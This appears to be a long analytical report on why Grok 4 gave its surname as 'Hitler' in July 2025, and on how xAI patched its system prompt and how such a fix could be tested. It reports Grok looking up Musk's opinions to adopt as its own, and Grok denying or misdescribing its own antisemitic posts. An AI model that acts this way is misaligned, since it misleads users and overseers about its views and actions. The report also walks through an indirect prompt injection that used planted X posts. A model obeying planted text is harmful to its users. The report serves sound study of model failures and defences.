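The first claim, that Grok 4 has no surname, matches the copies of the system prompt, but it explains little by itself because other chatbots have no surname either. The second, that the model therefore searches the internet, is worded as a general rule, yet some users received "none" or "4", and xAI does not say how often the model searched. In the third, "such as" implies that the meme was one of several bad results, but xAI names no others. xAI also uses "it" for both Grok 4 and the older model behind the 8 July posts, which is the same confusion xAI is trying to explain.

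xAI gave no logs, no failure rate and no reason why the model would take a joke as fact. Three days earlier, its apology for the 8 July posts had included times, a duration and a description of experiments. This time the company wrote only that it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" the problem, as Willison quotes it. Readers had no published tests to compare this with, because Grok 4 still had no safety report two days later, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. It covers refusals, deception and political bias, among other things, but includes no test of questions about the model's own identity.

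xAI also had an interest in this explanation, since a meme found on the internet is less embarrassing than a fault in the model. But in the same statement the company admitted something less flattering, that Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions.

### The searches for Musk's views

According to xAI, when a user asks "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but because it identifies itself as "Grok 4 by xAI", it searches for what the company or Musk has said. In xAI's explanation of the surname answer, the model likewise searches because it has no answer to a question about itself. The searches about Musk are much better documented publicly, so they are a useful check on xAI's account.

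Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer to a question about Israel and Palestine. The trace shows the query `from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)`, which returns only posts from Musk's account. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration, and Read describes one for a question about the candidates for mayor of New York. Grok 4 did not search for Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

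Willison found nothing in the system prompt telling the model to do this. His best guess was that Grok 4 identified itself as xAI's model and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for an opinion. He suggested that it might have "a weird sense of identity" and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave nearly the same explanation four days later. The company may have read his post, but it could also check its own records, and the public traces support its explanation.

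The traces about Musk make xAI's explanation of the surname more plausible, because they show the same model treating search results as a guide to its own views that same week. However, they cannot show that Grok 4 ran a search in Goodside's five chats, or that a search determined the reply.

Willison's trace includes a reason for searching: "It's a controversial topic, so searching for info might help." The system prompt contained a line about searching on controversial questions, but a question about a surname is not controversial. The model may have searched for its surname only because it lacked that fact, and the traces about Musk are weaker evidence for that explanation.

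A note from xAI suggests that Grok 4's tendency to search came partly from training. According to The Decoder, xAI had added the note, which concerned subjective questions, to the system prompt by 13 July. In it, xAI said that relying on the public statements of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised "a fix to the underlying model". If the surname answer had a similar origin, training made Grok 4 likely to search for information about itself, and the name came from the search results.

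### Whether Grok 4 learned the name in training

The name itself is unlikely to have come from Grok 4's training data, which appears to end about eight months before the 8 July posts. Oracle gives the cutoff as November 2024, and so does Glama's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a third-party guide to xAI's API. xAI lists the kinds of data it used, including public internet text and data from users, but gives no cutoff date. If the name had come from the training data, Grok 4 would give it without searching, even after the jokes had disappeared from X.

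A cutoff date usually applies to the first and largest stage of training. Developers can add newer text in later stages, which for Grok 4 included human feedback and training on selected examples. To add the posts this way, xAI would have had to train the model further between 8 July and its launch the next day, or update it in the three days before Goodside's test, and there is no sign that it did either.

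The "continuously updated" line in the system prompt does not change this, because Grok gets current information from its search tools, not from constant retraining. *Grok (xAI)*, a 2026 reference page on systems-analysis.ru, confirms that.

The training explanation could hold even if Grok 4 had never read about the 8 July posts. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected that xAI had quietly started running the @grok account on Grok 4 before the official launch. According to Read, Walls's evidence was that @grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and that Grok 4 also identified closely with Musk. If Walls is right, the same model produced "MechaHitler" on 8 July and "Hitler" a few days later, and both names could have come from a tendency it learned in training.

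The resemblance is real but weak evidence, because two models from the same company may share training data and instructions. According to press reports, Grok 3 wrote the 8 July posts. This theory would also need to explain why Grok 4 called itself Hitler without the old instructions that xAI blamed for the posts, and why it told other users "Smith" or "none".

Training may still have affected how readily Grok 4 gave the answer. After the 8 July posts, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that a change to the system prompt could not make other companies' models behave that way, and that the posts suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI. Willison added this view to his notes on the launch. In the case of the surname, a search can bring the word "Hitler" into a conversation, but a more cautious model might have refused to adopt it as a name. xAI did not address this in its statement.

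### Hyperstition by retrieval or by training

On 13 July, before xAI had explained anything, the X user Simon Smith called the answer "massively, massively concerning" in a post that TechIssuesToday reproduces. He attributed it to the "MechaHitler" incident and to hyperstition, in which a story comes true through repetition.

A story could reach a chatbot through its search results or through its training data. These two routes have very different consequences.

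| | Through retrieval | Through training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | As soon as the search tool can find the posts | When the developer next trains a model on text that includes them |
| Persistence | As long as the search keeps returning them | As long as the model is in use, and possibly in later models trained on the same text |
| Chats affected | Those in which the model searches | Potentially all, even with search off |
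| Remedy | Restrict the search, or tell the model how to treat the results | Filter the training data, or train the model to answer differently |

The timing suggests that Grok 4 retrieved the surname rather than learned it in training. Goodside's test came only four days after the 8 July posts. The trace that cites posts about the answer itself was produced less than a day after those posts, and no developer could have collected them and trained a new model on them in that time.

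Later models could learn about the incident from their training data. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a training cutoff of January 2026, six months after the incident, and xAI gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Grok 4.7. Both models' training data could therefore include the jokes, the news reports and xAI's explanation. Neither model would necessarily call itself Hitler as a result. Much of that text describes the answer as a fault, so a model might learn from it that the name was a mistake.

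If a later model did learn the name, an instruction not to search would not help. In the line it added in July, xAI also told Grok to trust its own knowledge, which would be bad advice if that knowledge were wrong. Emad Mostaque, who had posted the "Adolf" screenshot, suggested "explicitly" programming advanced AIs with "a sense of self to ground them". A developer could do part of this in the system prompt, by stating that the model has no surname, and part in training.

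### Hidden and planted instructions

Another possibility is that someone at xAI had given Grok 4 a name or persona in instructions that users could not see. This was worth considering because xAI had blamed the 8 July posts on instructions missing from its published files. If so, Grok 4 should have given the same name however users phrased the question, without needing to search, and xAI could have fixed the fault by deleting a line from those instructions.

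The copy of the standard prompt that Simon Willison saved on 11 July contains no persona or surname. It tells Grok not to mention its guidelines "unless the user explicitly asks for them", which Willison took as a sign that xAI was not trying to hide them. Users also received different answers, which counts against a fixed name.

Grok 4 Heavy could have had a hidden instruction, since nobody outside xAI could confirm its prompt. But some users also got "Hitler" from the standard version, and an instruction given only to Heavy would not explain those replies.

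The standard prompt had a line allowing Grok 4 to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, which may have contributed. Willison was surprised to find the line there, because xAI had just removed it from Grok 3's prompt. The line does not supply a name, but it could have made the model more likely to give an offensive one.

The instruction could also have come from outside the company. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone places instructions in text that a model is likely to retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Fabian Stelzer demonstrated this with Grok 3, as Willison described in February 2025. Posts on X paired the invented word "FriedGangliaPartyTrap" with an instruction to write a haiku. When a user later typed the word, Grok replied with a haiku praising the AI service Glif.

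Someone could have planted a post in the same way, telling Grok to give its surname as Hitler. From the outside, this would look almost the same as what xAI described, because in both cases the model searches and then replies "Hitler". Only the posts it retrieved would show the difference, and xAI published none of them. However, nobody appears to have reported a planted post, and the many ordinary jokes about "MechaHitler" are enough to explain the answer without one.

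In a test reported in xAI's model card, this kind of attack succeeded 2% of the time against the API version of Grok 4. That figure comes from August and from a version with added protections, so it is a poor guide to how the app behaved in July. The test also measures whether a model obeys malicious instructions, and a joke about "Grok Hitler" contains none.

### Account settings and faked screenshots

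Memory or custom instructions could explain Goodside's five chats, but not the same reply on several unconnected accounts. In research that Willison summarised in December 2024, Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. But a model that confused these details with its own identity would give the user's surname, not "Hitler", and the July 2025 copy of the prompt does not include them.

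Fabrication is even less likely as a general explanation, because xAI itself acknowledged the fault.

### Whether Grok 4 was joking

Grok 4 may have treated the question as an invitation to be provocative and answered for effect. Humour was part of the product's image from the start. The announcement of the first Grok, quoted by Read, promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak". The July 2025 prompt did not ask for jokes, but training could have made the model more likely to produce them.

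The main evidence for this reading is Grok's own explanation in a shared chat, where it described the name as a deliberate response to a playful request. One Hacker News commenter was unsure whether Grok could still see its earlier reasoning when it wrote this explanation. If it could not, it had only the question and its one-word reply, and would have had to invent a reason.

Grok 4 could also have been joking even if it searched for its surname. It could have found the meme, recognised it as a joke and repeated it. The news coverage would have encouraged this, because NPR had reported that the chatbot later described its use of "MechaHitler" as "pure satire". xAI says the searches found the meme, but not that the model believed it, and a one-word reply doesn't show whether it did.

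Stopping the search would keep the meme out of the conversation whether or not the model could already identify the name as a joke. If it could, a warning that web sources are unreliable would do little to stop it from using the name.

### Three tests that could have settled it

Each test below repeats Goodside's prompt and removes one possible source of the name. The table shows whether "Hitler" should still appear under each explanation.

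| Explanation | Search switched off | Search limited to material from before 8 July | API, without tools or xAI's app prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 found posts about the 8 July incident | No | No | No |
| It learned the name in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The app's prompt contained a hidden instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account memory or custom instructions supplied the name | Yes | Yes | No |
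| It made the joke without searching | Yes, at least sometimes | Yes, at least sometimes | Probably |

Switching off the search is the simplest test. If the model then stopped answering "Hitler", xAI would be right that the search was necessary, but the test would not show which material was responsible. Limiting the dates of the search results is more precise, because the model can still search and only the results change. The API test shows whether the name came from the model's parameters or from the app's instructions or the user's account. None of the three tests can show whether the model believed the meme or was joking about it, so an engineer would need the trace or a longer reply to find out.

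The date limit was technically possible. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of Grok's prompt, lists an `until:` filter for keyword search on X and a `to_date` setting for semantic search. An app user could have asked Grok to apply them and checked the trace to see whether it did. The prompt lists no date setting for the web search tool, so news articles about the 8 July posts could still have appeared unless the user also asked Grok to search only X. Weaver, a third-party guide to xAI's search settings for developers, lists an "off" mode and a date range for results.

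A control group for Goodside's test would have needed only five more chats. Suppose that he had repeated the prompt five times with search off and never received "Hitler". If the setting made no difference, the five "Hitler" replies could have fallen anywhere among the ten chats. There are 252 ways to choose five chats out of ten, so the probability that all five would be the ones with search on is:

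1/252 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

He would have needed to turn off memory and alternate between the two settings, so that new posts on X did not affect one group more than the other.

The API test was also cheap. Willison was already using Grok 4 through an outside service on 10 July, and reported a price of $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). If each reply used 1,000 tokens, mostly for reasoning, 100 attempts would have cost about $1.50. If none of 59 replies contained "Hitler", a tester could have said with 95% confidence that the name appeared in less than about 5% of replies, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05.

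The API did not show the model's reasoning, so a tester could have judged only the replies. xAI also reports separate results for the API and app versions of Grok 4, so a result from one might not apply fully to the other. According to a comment in another Hacker News discussion preserved on frontpage, Heavy was not available through the API, so this test could not be run on the version Goodside had used.

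No results from any of the three tests appear to have been published, although someone may have run them privately. In the Hacker News discussion of Goodside's post, readers argued about whether the answer was genuine, but none reported trying the prompt with search off. xAI was in the best position to run all three tests, on Heavy as well as the standard model, but it mentioned no such experiment in its statement. Now that Grok 4 has been withdrawn, probably only xAI could still run them, if it has kept the model and the search results from that time.

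## How xAI changed Grok's instructions

xAI dealt with the surname answer by adding text to Grok's system prompt. In its statement of 15 July, the company wrote that it had "tweaked the prompts" and shared the details on GitHub. Willison found two separate commits there, the entries in which GitHub records edits to files. One added the *identity instruction*, which covers questions about Grok itself and addresses the surname answer. The other added the *independence instruction*, which concerns Grok's opinions and mainly addresses its searches for Musk's views.

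Three days earlier, xAI had described removing the old code behind the 8 July posts. This time it had to write new instructions, because no line in the known prompt told Grok 4 to look up its surname.

### The identity instruction

xAI put the identity instruction in a file called `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`. The ending `.j2` indicates a template, a text with optional passages that software keeps or drops before sending the result to the model. The instruction applies when a user asks about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". It contains three directions, and each acts on a different step of the process that xAI described.

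| Step towards "Hitler" | Direction to Grok | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 decides to search for a surname | "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases" | The meme never enters the conversation |
| It accepts the results as facts about itself | Third-party sources "cannot be trusted" | It may read the jokes but does not believe them |
| It chooses a reply | "represent the identity you already know" | It answers from its prompt and training |

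The other instructions matter mainly because Grok 4 might still search after being told to avoid it. A system prompt influences a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee it, and "avoid" is weaker than a ban. xAI evidently expected some searches, because it told Grok to keep to its known identity even if the search results were about Grok.

Grok 4 may have been joking when it gave the name. The warning about sources does not address that possibility, but the instruction not to present an "externally-defined" identity does, because it rules out the name whether or not Grok believes it.

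"Cannot be trusted" could mean that Grok should give outside accounts of itself no weight, or that it may consider them but should not accept them without other evidence. Either reading keeps "Hitler" out of the surname answer. But a model that followed the first reading would also disregard a reliable newspaper's report of something Grok really did.

xAI later added "even when asked" to the direction about searching, so that Grok should avoid these searches even if the user requests one. Willison gives neither a date nor a reason for the addition. Users could probably get round the original wording by telling Grok to look itself up. The longer version still does not cover text that a user pastes into the chat, because the warning about sources mentions only the web and X.

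xAI's instruction discouraged the route to the offensive answer but didn't state the correct one, which is that Grok has no surname. What Grok "already knows" about its identity comes from the prompt's opening line, which gives its name and maker, and from its training. The model has to infer from these that the right answer is "none". It could still reply "4" or "xAI" without breaking the instruction, though those answers would be wrong but harmless.

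### The independence instruction

xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from what Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok had said they believed. If a user asks about such preferences, Grok should give its own reasoned view.

This allows Grok to form an opinion. According to xAI, the lack of one had led it to search for Musk's views. The identity instruction gives Grok no comparable replacement for a missing surname.

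The independence instruction does not mention searching, so Grok could still look up Musk's posts as long as it did not adopt his position. The reference to past Grok fits the chat in which the model searched for @grok's earlier statements on Israel and Palestine. It might also discourage Grok 4 from repeating opinions in the 8 July posts. But a surname is not a belief, so the instruction would do little to prevent the surname answer, and a developer trying to prevent a similar answer would need a different line. The Decoder nevertheless quoted it alone as xAI's response to both faults.

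BusinessGhana reports other edits in the same update. xAI seems to have removed a permission to be politically incorrect and a description of Grok's "fantastic" dry sense of humour. It also added an instruction to analyse current events and subjective claims in depth, using sources from all sides. The description of Grok's humour does not appear in the app prompt that simonw saved on 11 July, so it probably came from another file, perhaps the one for @grok.

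That leaves it unclear whether the independence instruction reached the private chats in which users documented the searches for Musk's views, because Willison does not name the file that received it. If xAI added it only to @grok's file, the published edit would not have affected those chats. If it did reach them, the new direction on subjective claims may have come with it and would conflict with the identity instruction. For a question about Grok's opinion of a politician, the identity instruction would require Grok to avoid searching because the question concerns its preferences, but the new direction would require it to look for diverse sources because the question also calls for a subjective claim.

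### The date of the change

xAI announced the changes on 15 July, but it had probably added the identity instruction two days earlier. The line is missing from simonw's copy of 11 July and present in an unofficial copy labelled 13 July, with the same wording that Willison quoted on 15 July. The later copy contains several other edits.

| Part of the prompt | Copy of 11 July | Copy labelled 13 July | Reports of the 15 July update |
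|---|---|---|---|
| Identity instruction | Absent | Present | Present |
| "even when asked" | Absent | Absent | Added later |
| Independence instruction | Absent | Absent | Present, in a different file |
| "Politically incorrect" claims | Allowed if well substantiated | Allowed with empirical evidence, not anecdotes | Permission removed, according to BusinessGhana |
| Views that Grok should assume are biased | Those from the media | Those from the media and X users | Those from the media |
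| Users who demand a particular answer format | No rule | Grok may ignore the demand on subjective political questions | Not mentioned |

Only the identity instruction clearly covered Goodside's prompt. Two of the edits in the 13 July copy also relate to the surname answer. The warning about bias now included X users, whose jokes were the likely source of the name, but it was part of a line about controversial questions, and a surname is not controversial. The permission to ignore a required format would have helped with questions about Israel and Palestine that demanded one-word answers, but not with Goodside's "no other text", because his question was not political.

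The person who saved the copy could have labeled it with the wrong date. But the copy lacks the phrase "even when asked", which shows that it reflects an early version of the instruction, and The Decoder independently reported on 13 July that xAI had recently updated the prompt. If the label is right, xAI responded within about a day of Goodside's first post, and its claim to have acted "immediately" is fair. A "Hitler" reply from 14 July may then have come from a model that already had the instruction.

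The commit's date on GitHub would show when xAI published the line, but xAI updated the files by hand and could have changed Grok's live prompt earlier.

### The promised fix to the model

In the prompt note that The Decoder reported on 13 July, xAI wrote that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". The note concerned Grok's views on subjective questions, not its surname. The same training change might have helped with both faults, but xAI did not promise that it would.

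xAI does not appear to have announced that it completed this fix. In its statement of 15 July it mentioned only the prompts, continued monitoring and further adjustments "as needed". In November it released a successor, Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to be more honest and less *sycophantic*, meaning less inclined to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. It mentions neither the surname nor the searches for Musk's views.

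xAI did not announce a change to the model, but it could have made one quietly. According to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*, xAI gradually moved users to early versions of Grok 4.1 between 1 and 14 November without telling them. Users who noticed an improvement in Grok 4 would have had little way to tell whether xAI had retrained the model or rewritten its prompt.

### How far the published prompts can be trusted

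xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* identifies xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies to have made theirs public. Igor Babuschkin of xAI defended the policy in a now-deleted post that Willison quotes, writing "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason" and explaining that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

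xAI's staff updated the published files by hand, so the files could lag behind the prompts in use. They could also be incomplete, since the line about offending people that xAI quoted in its apology of 12 July had never appeared in their history.

Willison recommended that xAI update the files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would remove the lag, but the record might still be incomplete, because an automatic copy of the usual prompt files could also have missed the instructions that reached @grok through the upstream code.

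The text Grok receives may differ from the prompt file, even when the file is current and complete. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese article on the prompts of May 2025, reproduces a Grok 3 template with settings for search and memory. These settings determine whether the software includes certain lines about what Grok can do, so the same file could produce different prompts for two users.

There is good evidence beyond the published file that the standard Grok 4 received the identity instruction. The copy labelled 13 July probably comes from a chat in which Grok repeated its own prompt, and its wording matches the commit. Language models are good at repeating text they are given, and people who use different methods to extract a prompt tend to recover the same one. Grok could have recited the line from GitHub instead, but only if xAI had already published it there. There is no confirmed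 copy of the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, the model on which Goodside documented the fault, from either before or after the change.

### Other repairs open to xAI

xAI could have written the missing fact into the prompt, in a line such as "Your name is Grok 4 and you have no surname". The prompt already contained similar facts about xAI's products, including which apps offered Grok 3's voice mode. It also told Grok that it did not know the subscription prices, that it should not make them up, and which web page to recommend instead. A line about the surname could have followed the same pattern at the cost of one sentence.

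Such a line would answer only one question. Mostaque's screenshot already showed Heavy giving its first name as "Adolf", and users could also ask for a birthplace or a religion. Critics described xAI's repair as whack-a-mole, a description that fits a list of individual facts better than a general rule about identity. xAI could also have used both approaches, keeping the general rule for unforeseen questions and stating the plain fact for the one that many people were asking.

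A stricter option was to withhold the search tool for questions about Grok's identity, since a model can fail to follow an instruction not to search. The Grok 3 template of May 2025 included a setting called `disable_search`, so xAI's software already distinguished between conversations with and without search.

The difficulty is deciding when to use the setting. xAI would need a classifier, a program that sorts questions into types, to recognise the relevant ones before Grok began its answer. As an invented example, suppose that 1 question in 1,000 concerns Grok's identity, and that the classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 questions:

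- 100 concern Grok's identity, and the classifier catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 concern something else, and the classifier wrongly flags 999 of them.

Grok would lose access to search on more than ten ordinary questions for each identity question that the classifier caught. Some questions about Grok also need a search, such as whether the service is down today.

xAI could instead have let Grok search and filtered the results. Grok's X search tools could already exclude particular words or accounts, and software could have applied such exclusions automatically. Choosing them is harder. Blocking posts by @grok would have done little, because the most popular jokes came from other people's accounts. Blocking "MechaHitler" would have let through "Grok Hitler" and the accurate reports of the surname answer. Blocking every page that mentions both Grok and Hitler would have worked for this name,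 but Grok could then not have answered a user who wanted to read about the incident. Filters are better suited to text that is dangerous in any conversation, such as planted instructions, than to a joke that causes trouble only when a model applies it to itself.

The remaining option was to train the model to have the "sense of self" that Mostaque had called for. One method is *character training*, which teaches a model a consistent personality and set of values. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues applied it to three openly available models and eleven personas, such as a humorous one and a caring one. They wrote a set of principles for each persona and had a model answer in character with those principles in its prompt. They then trained the target model to prefer these answers to its usual ones. Finally, they trained it on reflections it had written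 about its own character and conversations it had held with itself.

The trained personas withstood prompts designed to break them better than personas set by a system prompt did. General ability hardly changed. This gives some support to Mostaque's suggestion, because it indicates that training can establish a model's character more firmly than an instruction can. But the study did not test whether a trained persona would resist ten search results that agree on a false name.

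Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4 in xAI's testing, which is a reason for caution. TechRepublic reports that xAI adapted the training systems it had built for Grok 4 to work on "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment". xAI tested the result partly on 45 role-play scenarios that measure emotional intelligence. The model card also reports a sycophancy test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4.1's sycophancy rate was 19% when it reasoned first and 23% when it did not, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI says that its training against sycophancy lowered the rate, so other differences between the models presumably raised it.

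A user's wrong suggestion differs from a wrong name in a search result, but the model has to keep its own answer in both cases. Work on Grok's personality did not make it better at this. A developer who wants a model to have a stable identity would need to train for that specifically and test the model with misleading text about itself.

Training also takes longer than editing a prompt, and xAI needed a fix within days. Adding a line to the prompt was a sensible first step, since it was quick, outsiders could read the line, and xAI could remove it if it caused problems. But developers who used Grok 4 through the API wrote their own system prompts, so an app that gave the model a search tool would not have had the identity instruction unless its developer added it.

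## Checking whether the fix worked and what it cost

On 15 July 2025 xAI wrote that it had "mitigated" the surname answer and was "actively monitoring" Grok, but it did not publish a count of "Hitler" replies before and after the change. Willison, who documented the new prompt lines that day, did not report asking the question again. It is unclear whether any user later repeated Goodside's five chats systematically. A lack of new screenshots would be weak evidence that the fix had worked, because users had less reason to ask the question or post the reply once the joke was old.

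The clearest public sign of the monitoring is the phrase "even when asked", which xAI later added to the identity instruction. Someone at the company may have noticed that Grok still searched for itself when a user told it to. It is not known whether any such search led Grok to answer "Hitler".

When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November, it said it had tested the model with its production system prompt, the text that accompanies real users' questions. That is the right way to check a fix made in the prompt. But the tests covered abuse, "concerning propensities" such as deception, and dangerous capabilities, and xAI reported no questions about the model's name.

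### How many clean answers a check would need

Suppose that a tester asks for the surname n times after the repair and never gets "Hitler". If the true rate of that answer is p and the chats are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean runs. For a limit of 1%, it gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299.

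| Clean runs, with no "Hitler" | Upper limit on the true rate | Most "Hitler" replies to expect if 10,000 users ask |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 500 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 100 |

Repeating Goodside's five-chat test after the fix could have shown that something had changed, but not that the answer "Hitler" had become rare. His run implied that his prompt produced that answer at least about 55% of the time, and at that rate five chats in a row would avoid it only about 2% of the time.

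If the tester decides in advance to allow one "Hitler" reply, establishing a limit of 5% on the rate takes 93 runs instead of 59. Deciding in advance matters because a tester who keeps adding runs until the figure looks good will understate the rate.

To keep the runs independent, the tester should spread them over several days and accounts, with memory switched off. But if the jokes and news reports drop out of the top search results over time, Grok may stop answering "Hitler" whether or not the instruction works.

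A tester could solve this with a control, by asking the same questions on the same day with the old prompt and the new one. If neither prompt produces "Hitler", the test doesn't show whether the fix worked. An outsider could have tried this through the API by running the saved 11 July prompt with and without the identity instruction, giving the model a search tool both times. The result would have been indirect evidence of how the app behaved.

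### Which questions to ask

Asking Grok "What is your surname?" fifty-nine times would test only that wording. Grok might apply the instruction to "surname" but still search when someone asks for its "last name" or "full name". The test should also include Goodside's phrase "no other text".

Tests of the fix can also vary the language, since a fix that works in English may fail in French. BOOM's *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears* (2025) reports that when X briefly suspended the @grok account in August 2025, the account gave different reasons for the suspension in different languages.

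Because the ban on searching applies "even when asked", a third kind of variation is needed, in which the user orders Grok to search for its surname. If Grok does not search, the test shows that the ban holds, but not what Grok would do with the jokes if it read them. To find that out, the tester would have to paste some of them into the chat and then ask for the surname.

Three wordings, two languages, two versions of the model, and questions with and without an order to search make 24 combinations. At 59 runs each, that is 1,416 chats. A smaller test with three runs per combination would take only 72 chats, but it could miss a fault confined to one combination. If one combination produced "Hitler" half the time and the others never did, the smaller test would miss the fault one time in eight.

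The full test would still have been affordable for the standard Grok 4. Output for its 708 chats would have cost about $11 at the API price, assuming 1,000 tokens per reply, with input and searches extra. For Heavy, a tester would have had to use the app. Another 708 chats there would have taken about 19 hours, assuming each reply took 98.54 seconds, the time one user waited for Heavy to refuse to show its prompt.

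Each reply should be classed as correct ("none"), wrong but harmless ("4" or "Smith"), or offensive ("Hitler" or "Adolf"). The tester should also record whether the reasoning trace shows a search. An inoffensive answer without a search suggests that the ban on searching worked, while one after a search suggests that Grok disregarded the results. xAI would have to repeat the test after later edits to the prompt, including edits unrelated to names.

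### Products with other prompts

The identity instruction was in a prompt file for Grok 4, so it would not apply to xAI's other products unless someone copied it into their own prompt files. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists five sets of prompts in xAI's public repository, including separate ones for Grok 3, the @grok account and a feature that explains posts on X.

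The API is the largest gap, because outside developers write their own prompts. However, the institute's list includes "injected prefix prompts" for models that xAI serves through the API. xAI adds this text to developers' conversations itself, so it had a way to extend the repair to them.

For example, in August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through the API, with "speak french" as his only system prompt. GPT-5 gave the correct date in French, so it had apparently received the date from a hidden prompt that his own did not replace.

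It is unclear whether xAI ever put the identity instruction in such a prefix. A collection of prompts on the site of the GitHub user elifuzz includes a possible example of such a prefix. Its copy of the prompt for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, is dated 1 August 2025 and opens with long safety instructions that take priority over everything after them. These instructions cover weapons, hacking and similar dangers, but not questions about the model's identity.

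### The instruction in later versions of Grok

A prompt fix also has to be carried over to new models. The available copies of their prompts, all unofficial, suggest that this one may not have been.

| Model | Date on the copy | Identity instruction | Independence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 21 July 2025 | Absent | Absent |
| Grok 4.1 beta | 24 December 2025 | Absent | Absent |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 February 2026 | Absent | Present, with a ban on some searches |
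| Grok 4.3 beta | 27 April 2026 | Absent | Absent, but the copy is probably incomplete |

The Grok 4 copy in the first row, from elifuzz's collection, is dated six days after xAI announced the fix, yet it has the same older wording on "politically incorrect" claims and media bias as the 11 July copy. Somebody probably saved the text earlier than its listed date, so the dates in the other rows may be unreliable too.

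The Grok 4.1 copy raises the same doubt. It still lists only Grok 3 and Grok 4 as available models, and it still permits politically incorrect claims, though xAI had reportedly stopped permitting them in July. Either the copy mixes old and new text, or xAI built the new prompt from a version that predated the fix. Programmers often lose fixes this way. A summary on another site, *Grok 4.1 Beta*, also shows neither instruction, but it adds little evidence because it dates the model to late 2024 or early 2025, before Grok 4 existed.

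The evidence for Grok 4.2 is better because the copy is long and appears complete, and a separate page, *Grok 4.2*, quotes the same independence instruction. xAI had rewritten that instruction to cover searching, which the July 2025 version did not mention. For personal opinions on contentious political topics that don't require a search, Grok must "NOT search for or rely on beliefs" from Musk, xAI or past Grok. A surname is not a political topic, so the new wording does not replace the identity instruction.

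Other parts of the Grok 4.2 prompt may reduce the risk. One line says that Grok does not follow a religion, a plain statement of the kind the prompt lacked about its surname. Another tells it not to support slurs or stereotypes about any group. The search tools for X return three posts by default instead of ten, so a typical search brings in fewer jokes, although keyword search still sorts posts by "Top".

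Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026) is the most recent version of the prompt available for this report. It describes the model's tools, including those for searching the web and X, but does not give the model's name or maker. The copy is missing some text, which could include an identity instruction.

It is unclear whether the fix still works in Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. SpaceXAI still listed its prompt repository as public in August 2026, but the repository may not match the prompts in use. In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. SpaceXAI could also drop a line of the fix from the prompt each time it releases a model, and Grok 4.6 came only a month after the previous flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model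 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

A missing instruction does not mean the fault came back. xAI may have trained later models to handle such questions, or moved the rule to a part of the prompt that nobody has copied. The only way to find out is to ask the models for their surname.

### Grok's accounts of its own actions

A model instructed to distrust outside sources about itself avoids false names, but it may be unable to report what it has really done. Grok had trouble reporting its own actions even before xAI added the instruction.

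On 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts, Grok denied making them. Newsio's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok said it "never made comments praising Hitler", but also that it could not "confirm or deny" the statements. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* quotes another reply: "I didn’t make any antisemitic comments yesterday or ever." FOX 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* reports that at another point Grok acknowledged the comments and called them a "sarcastic jab".

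These replies came several days before the fix, so the identity instruction cannot have caused them. More likely, Grok had no record of the posts, which came from other conversations and which xAI was deleting. In the reply that Fox Business quotes, Grok went on to say it was designed to be respectful, accurate and helpful, so it seems to have inferred what it had done from how it was supposed to behave.

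The second case came a month after the repair, when X briefly suspended the @grok account on Monday 11 August. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that there was no official explanation. Grok told users that the suspension followed its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

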